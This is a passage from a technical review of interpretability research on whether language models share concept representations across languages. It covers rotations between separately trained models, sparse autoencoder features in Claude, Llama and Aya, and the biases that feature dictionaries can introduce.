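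The match also appears in models with designs other than Goldfish. Five models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, built by different research groups for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian, averaged 0.71 on translated sentences and 0.18 on shuffled ones. However, Zhou and colleagues checked only the Goldfish texts for foreign material. The Polish model also has the design of Qwen2.5, a multilingual family, and if its developers started from Qwen2.5's trained parameters, it would not be a single-language model.

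### From one model's space to another's

CKA shows that two spaces have similar shapes but doesn't provide a map between them. Zhou and colleagues therefore fitted three kinds of map on about 4,000 translated sentences per pair and tested them on about 1,000 others. The table shows translation retrieval in the last layer, averaged over all pairs. In the harder test, the candidates also include the sentences used for fitting.

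| Map | Retrieval | Retrieval, harder test | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.0% | 2.26 |
| Rotation | 88.7% | 77.5% | 0.69 |
| Any linear map plus a constant | 81.4% | 66.3% | 0.44 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 64.3% | 0.46 |

The rotation found the most translations, although it is the least flexible of the three maps. The other two can shrink or stretch directions to reduce the error, which distorts the angles that retrieval depends on. In the middle layers, the rotation did even better. On the harder test, it found 98 percent of the French translations of English sentences, 99 percent of the Russian, 98 percent of the Chinese and 92 percent of the Arabic.

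The spaces are still far from identical. In layer 8, the error left after rotation was 79 to 93 percent as large as the target vectors. Retrieval succeeds anyway because the error is spread over many directions that the target model hardly uses, with about nine-tenths of it outside the ten most important directions. The models represent the main differences between sentences similarly, though much of the smaller variation doesn't match.

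The third experiment tests whether one model can use the other's representations. An English model processes "The capital of France is", and the researchers save its vectors for "France". A German model then processes the equivalent German sentence about another country, such as Japan. The researchers replace its vectors for the country's name with the rotated English ones, in every layer from a chosen one to the last. If the German model can use the English vectors, "Paris" should become more likely. The researchers form 870 such pairs from 30 countries.

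Rotated English vectors made "Paris" or its equivalent more likely in 85 percent of the German cases, compared with 98 percent for the German model's own vectors. Across French, German, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese, rotated English vectors succeeded in 66 to 85 percent of cases and each model's own vectors in 76 to 98 percent. Random vectors with the same overall statistics succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English vectors less than half. Zhou and colleagues had fitted the rotations on whole sentences from other texts and did not adjust them for this task.

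They describe the outcome as flipping the German model's prediction, but they count a success whenever the right answer became more likely than before, even if another answer was still more likely. They also chose the starting layer separately for each language, partly based on how well the rotation worked. With a fixed starting layer, the German figure is 80 percent. The next table shows results with that fixed layer for other kinds of fact, again from English to German.

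| Fact | Cases | German model's own vectors | Rotated English | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 870 | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| City to country | 870 | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
| Country to continent | 398 | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
| Landmark to city | 450 | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
| Work to author | 132 | 54.5 | 47.0 | 17.4 |
| Work to composer | 56 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 64.3 |
| Invention to inventor | 56 | 55.4 | 69.6 | 39.3 |

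The random column ranges from 5 to 64 percent, so the chance level for each row is its own random score, not 50 percent. Rotated English beats random vectors in every row. In the last two rows it also beats the German model's own vectors, which is hard to explain except as noise in small samples.

### What separate texts still have in common

A rotation fitted on translations contains information that neither model had, but not much. A rotation of a 768-dimensional space has $768 \times 767 / 2 = 294{,}528$ adjustable values, while 4,000 target vectors consist of about three million numbers, so the rotation can't store even the sentences used to fit it. It also has no information about the test sentences or about France in particular. The translations supply the orientation, which is arbitrary in separately trained models. For word vectors in closely related languages, even the orientation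 was recoverable from the texts alone, without translations. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether the same is true of their language models.

Foreign text is a more serious concern, since supposedly English collections often contain other languages. Zhou and colleagues ran a language classifier over 5,000 lines of each Goldfish training text. In the eight languages other than English, at most 0.1 percent of lines were English, or about one megabyte in a gigabyte, which is too little to teach a model much English. Swahili, which they used only in a side test, had 1.5 percent. A classifier that labels whole lines doesn't detect single English words within a line, but such words matter much less here than in a joint model, because the separate German and English models don't share an embedding for a word like "Paris".

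The classifier also can't detect a translated book, such as a Hindi Bible, because the text is all in one language. The sources of *Goldfish* include Bible translations, translated example sentences from Tatoeba, and the proceedings of Nunavut's parliament in Inuktitut and English. Tatoeba is also one of the four test collections, so some models may have been trained on sentences they were later tested on, although results on the other three test collections were much the same. The amount of translated text in the nine main collections is unknown.

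A model trained on a single language cannot match a sentence with its translation, as a joint model could, because it processes only one of them. But the two texts are still not independent evidence about the world, because one is derived from the other.

That leaves grammar, word statistics and subject matter as alternatives to a common world. Some of the evidence favours grammar, which was the best predictor of CKA and transferred more easily than names between the BERT models. Søgaard and colleagues also found that the kinds of words that match best vary by language. Their English–Spanish map, learned without a dictionary, translated 81 percent of nouns and 66 percent of verbs. From English to Hungarian, the same method translated 27 percent of nouns but 53 percent of the words that aren't nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. If the world alone shaped the vectors, words for things should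 match best. Hungarian nouns have more than ten cases, which divide each noun's occurrences among many forms, so grammar can obscure a match in meaning.

But grammar can't explain the experiment with capitals, because "France" and "Japan" behave alike grammatically. Word frequency can't explain it either, because how often a country's name appears doesn't indicate what its capital is. The rotated vector has to carry information about which country it represents, and the two models must have learned this from what people write about each country in English and German.

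Those authors may write similar things because the countries are the same, or because both collections contain the same sort of web pages and encyclopedia articles. Training separate models on deliberately different subject matter would help separate these explanations. The closest existing test is the one with word vectors from debates, Wikipedia and medical documents. The search without a dictionary failed whenever the sources differed, but the map still worked reasonably well in many of those combinations when identical words were used to fix the orientation. At least part of the common shape therefore survives a change of topic.

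## Shared concept features inside large language models

Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model such as Claude 3 Sonnet with translated text or another link between languages removed. They can only look inside the trained model for features that respond to the same meaning in several languages, like the Golden Gate Bridge feature, and then infer what caused them.

### Splitting a model's activity into features

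Single neurons are a poor place to look for shared concepts because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, mention a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It would be a mistake to count this neuron as a concept feature shared between English and Korean.

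A sparse autoencoder looks for directions with a single meaning instead. It rebuilds the model's vector $x$ from a few active features, and in its basic form learns by minimising

$$\Big\lVert x - b - \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so most features stay at zero for any given token. The formula doesn't refer to languages or meanings, so researchers label each feature afterwards by reading the text that activates it most.

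A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse features and learns to predict the output of a layer's neurons from their input. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature takes its input from the model's state at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer and all later ones. Researchers can then trace which features influence which others as the model produces an answer.

With either method, a feature counts as shared if the same dictionary entry responds to the same meaning in two languages. Both languages must use the same direction for this to happen, and zero-shot transfer also requires this. A dictionary would therefore probably have separate entries for Gaber and colleagues' two copies of English, even though the two copies' embeddings had similar structures.

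### The opposite of "small" in three languages

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic. They prompted the model in English, French and Chinese to complete a sentence with the opposite of "small".

The model used a similar mechanism each time. Some features represented smallness and others the request for an antonym, and together they activated features for largeness. Separate features represented the sentence's language and helped select a word in that language. Lindsey and colleagues grouped 27 features as multilingual partly because they respond to text in many languages, so these features weren't a random sample. Twenty of them were active in all three sentences, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified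 diagram for all three.

To test whether the model uses these features, researchers suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features taken from an English sentence. The model then gave a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, in the language of the prompt. The researchers raised the synonym features to six times their normal activity, though the answer changed at about four times in each language. When they replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, also taken from an English sentence, the model gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages.

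"Small" and "小" share no tokens, so the shared features can't be a response to the spelling of the test word. But the model may still have learned to match English with Chinese during training through names and numerals in Chinese text. It may also have learned the match from dictionaries and translated pages, or from how people use the two words to describe the same things. The three sentences are translations of each other, so they are a good test of whether a feature follows meaning, but they don't show how the feature arose. The interventions show that the model uses the shared features, which is compatible with every explanation of their origin.

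Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their diagrams give a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes.

### Overlap across whole paragraphs

For a broader measure, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude translate English paragraphs on many topics into French and Chinese. For each pair of versions and each layer, they listed the features that were active anywhere in the text. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets, the overlap is

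$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

This number has to be compared with a baseline because long texts share many active features even when they are unrelated. If every feature has a 1 percent chance of being active on any token, independently of the text, then a given feature is active at least once in a text of $n$ tokens with probability $q = 1 - 0.99^n$. The expected overlap between two unrelated texts is then about $q/(2-q)$, which is 5 percent for texts of 10 tokens and 46 percent for texts of 100. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the translations with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

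In the middle layers, the translations shared many more features than the unrelated paragraphs did, while features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese. If a shortage of parameters forced languages to share features, the larger model should have shared fewer. But this compares only two models, which may also differ in their training text and in how well their feature dictionaries describe them.

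In a later informal note in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) report that the overlap between translations grows with the length of the text. This could be the statistical effect above, or the model could be representing the meaning more fully as it processes more context. They compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs with the last ones, which are about equally long. The last sentences usually overlapped more. Between unrelated paragraphs, the first sentences overlapped more, so the increase seems to depend on the content.

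The paragraph test rules out mostly the same explanations as the antonym test. For English and Chinese, shared spelling can explain only a small part of the overlap, such as features for numerals. Human translations would make the test stricter, because Claude translated the paragraphs and may tend to produce phrasings that models in its own family represent similarly.

### Grammatical features in 23 languages

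Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features of grammar, such as plural number, past tense and masculine gender, in two models with 8 billion parameters each. Llama 3 was trained on text that was over 90 percent English, and Aya 23 was built to support 23 languages.

For each grammatical category and language, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise the category from the vectors in the middle layer. They then estimated how much each autoencoder feature affected the classifier's decision and kept the 32 most influential. The overlap between languages, measured as for the paragraphs, reached up to 50 percent, which means that two languages shared about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that mark it.

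Random choice can't explain this, because the dictionary has about 33,000 features and two random sets of 32 would usually have none in common. The average overlap between different grammatical categories was only 14 percent, which suggests that few of the features are influential for almost any category. The overlap was higher where languages mark two categories with the same ending or pronoun, and reached 41 percent for singular and masculine.

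Brinkmann and colleagues then deleted features from Llama 3's vectors. When they removed every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the classifiers' average accuracy fell to 61 percent, close to chance. Removing only the quarter of these features with the widest and strongest influence lowered it to 64 percent. Removing features that were influential in just one language lowered accuracy much less.

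To test whether the features affect the model's own behaviour, and not only a classifier's decisions, the researchers also changed single features while the model translated short sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed a verb's tense or a pronoun's gender and rarely affected other grammatical categories. For some categories, changing one feature wasn't enough, and strong interventions sometimes produced nonsense.

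Grammatical gender helps separate the explanations. A model may have one feature for "he" and "il" because both usually refer to men, but the world can't explain why the German word for table, "Tisch", is masculine and the French word, "table", is feminine. A feature that helps recognise gender in both languages must therefore partly reflect how gender works in grammar, for example that articles, adjectives and pronouns agree with the noun. This supports the idea that similar grammar contributes to sharing. But 15 languages don't provide 15 independent cases, because many are related and the training text linked them through translations, shared tokens and code-switching.

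In *The Same but Different* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues examined circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task, in multilingual and single-language models of English and Chinese. They report evidence that models use the same circuit where the two languages have the same grammatical process. Shared tokens and parameters can't explain a match between separately trained single-language models, just as they couldn't in the earlier comparisons of whole representation spaces.

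### Features for one language

Some features are specific to one language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched about two million features in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, using text in 15 languages. They found 540 such features, most in the middle and late layers. Features shared by at least nine languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers.

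The 0.03 percent figure for language-specific features excludes those that are active on few tokens. To be counted, a feature had to be active on more than 10 percent of the tokens and in at least 98 percent of the examples in some language, and less than half as often in every other language. A feature that responded only to the Korean word for "bridge" would be active on too few tokens to qualify. The shared features passed a similar frequency test, so they probably represent common patterns such as punctuation or sentence structure more often than particular concepts.

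Suppressing those of the 540 features that were tied to one language made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Activating them made the model write in that language. Some of the features may track style as much as language. The automatic description of one English feature refers to fillers, hesitations and other signs of conversation, and another's refers to numbers, dates and proper nouns in formal writing.

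These results are compatible with shared concepts, because a model that writes in 15 languages has to keep track of which one it is using. But they rule out the extreme view that the model converts all text into one common code and keeps no record of which language it was in.

### How the dictionary can create or hide sharing

The text used to train a dictionary may also affect which features look shared. Suppose the model represents "bridge" in Korean as $u+v$, where $u$ is a direction for bridges in any language and $v$ is a direction for Korean. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles to each other.

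A dictionary trained only on English text would include $u$, but nothing in its training data would lead it to include $v$. It would describe the Korean word with the English bridge feature and leave $v$ in the reconstruction error, which would make the two languages look more alike than they are.

A dictionary trained on both languages could have the opposite problem, with different features for the English and Korean bridges although the model represents both with $u$. Separate features for $u$ and $v$ each have an activity of 1, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single feature for "bridge in Korean", pointing along $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$, has an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.4\lambda$. Training therefore favours the combined feature if the dictionary has room for it. This should happen more in large dictionaries and for common concepts.

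Brinkmann and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the Pile, a mostly English collection of text. To check whether the Llama 3 autoencoder worked in other languages, they replaced the model's vectors with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. A score of 1 means it predicted as well as before, and 0 means it did as badly as if the vectors had been deleted.

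| Language | Score |
|---|---|
| French | 0.93 |
| English | 0.93 |
| German | 0.90 |
| Japanese | 0.88 |
| Turkish | 0.85 |
| Chinese | 0.81 |

The dictionary describes French as well as it describes English, but it misses more of Chinese. The missing part may contain Chinese-specific information, in which case the measured overlap with Chinese would be too high. The English-heavy text could also help explain why Llama 3 and Aya 23 had similar amounts of overlap despite their very different training.

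*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares dictionaries more directly. It uses one set of autoencoders trained on English Wikipedia and another trained on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in 21 languages, with the same two models and settings. The multilingual set gave better control over Gemma 2's output language and better preserved its writing quality. The advantage was smaller for Llama 3.1. The paper also examines an existing, mostly English set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1. At every layer, languages were harder to tell apart in these dictionaries' features than in the model's own vectors. You would expect this if a dictionary leaves out directions such as $v$, although the design of these dictionaries may also have contributed.

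The comparison shows that a dictionary's training text affects language control. It doesn't include a count of the concept features the languages share under each dictionary, so the size of the bias in the studies above is still unknown.

Dictionaries can also miss signals that a model uses, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding signal. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied the vector at the end of one translation prompt into another. In the middle layers of a Gemma 3 model, copying a vector from a translation into English made the output switch to English, even when the vector came from an unrelated sentence. The average difference between the two kinds of prompt vectors worked as well, so the signal behaves like a single direction. Yet no set of sparse features reproduced the effect. In a later layer, the features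 clearly distinguished related languages, but changing them at the end of the prompt did not change the model's choice.

### Changing the mixture of languages

Among these dictionary studies, the one by Harrasse and colleagues comes closest to an experiment on causes. They trained 12-layer GPT-2-style models on web text in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up 20 to 90 percent of the text, depending on the model. They trained one more model without English. They then trained cross-layer transcoders on text balanced across languages, to keep the dominant language from taking up most of the dictionary.

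They scored each feature by how evenly the passages that activated it were spread across the languages. The score is the same entropy that Shao and colleagues used to filter for mixed pages, divided by its maximum. With five languages, a feature active in only one scores 0, one split evenly between two scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1. In every 12-layer model, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model without English had the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6.

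This rules out one explanation, that the other languages match only because each of them matches English. Harrasse and colleagues also call the shared space a fundamental property of the architecture. Their experiment doesn't support that, because all the models used one tokenizer for all languages, and the researchers did not remove translations or mixed-language pages from the web text. The score also doesn't measure meaning, since a feature for commas could be spread evenly over five languages, so their diagrams of individual prompts are better evidence of shared concepts than the averages.

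One of these diagrams suggests that the amount of training text in a language affects whether a model uses shared features for that language. When asked for the opposite of "men", the model trained on 90 percent English failed in Arabic, and the group of features for men and women was missing from its Arabic diagram. Artificially adding these features produced the right answer, so the model had evidently learned the concept but did not activate it from an Arabic sentence. In models trained on at most 50 percent English, the group also appeared in Arabic.

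Harrasse and colleagues also trained four-layer models on simple children's stories translated into all five languages. The scores were similar in every layer of these models. They attribute this to the small number of layers, but the training text also differed, so either difference could be the cause. The result suggests that fully translated training text isn't enough to produce the pattern seen in the deeper models.

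### The missing measurement

A search of 2026 preprints found no study that removed translations or anchor tokens from a model's training text and then counted shared dictionary features. The closest study, *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, varied the amount of translated text but examined individual neurons instead of dictionary features.

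The missing experiment would combine the two kinds of research. Researchers would choose two languages with different scripts, such as English and Korean, and train one model on ordinary text and others with one link between the languages removed. One would use separate token numbers for each language, another would train on text without translations, even on separate pages, and a third would train on text without mixed-language pages. A final model would lack all three links. Each version would need several training runs and the same amount of text in each language.

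The researchers would then train dictionaries of the same size on equal amounts of English and Korean text from each model. They would measure feature overlap on human translations that none of the models had processed, and subtract the overlap between unrelated paragraphs. They would also check whether activating a feature found in English changes the answer in Korean, and report the reconstruction error for each language.

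Comparing dictionaries between models is difficult because separately trained dictionaries differ in most of their features, even when only the random starting values differ. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible solution by training a single dictionary for four language models from different developers, with a separate encoder and decoder for each model. This dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much of the variation in the models' vectors as four dedicated dictionaries did. But training rewards such a dictionary for describing all the models with the same features, which could obscure the difference the experiment is meant to detect. Repeated runs with separate dictionaries would be a useful check.

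If the model without ties had no shared features, it could still have learned the same concepts twice, once for each language, in different directions. Fitting a rotation between its English and Korean vectors, as researchers do with separately trained models, would help show whether it did.
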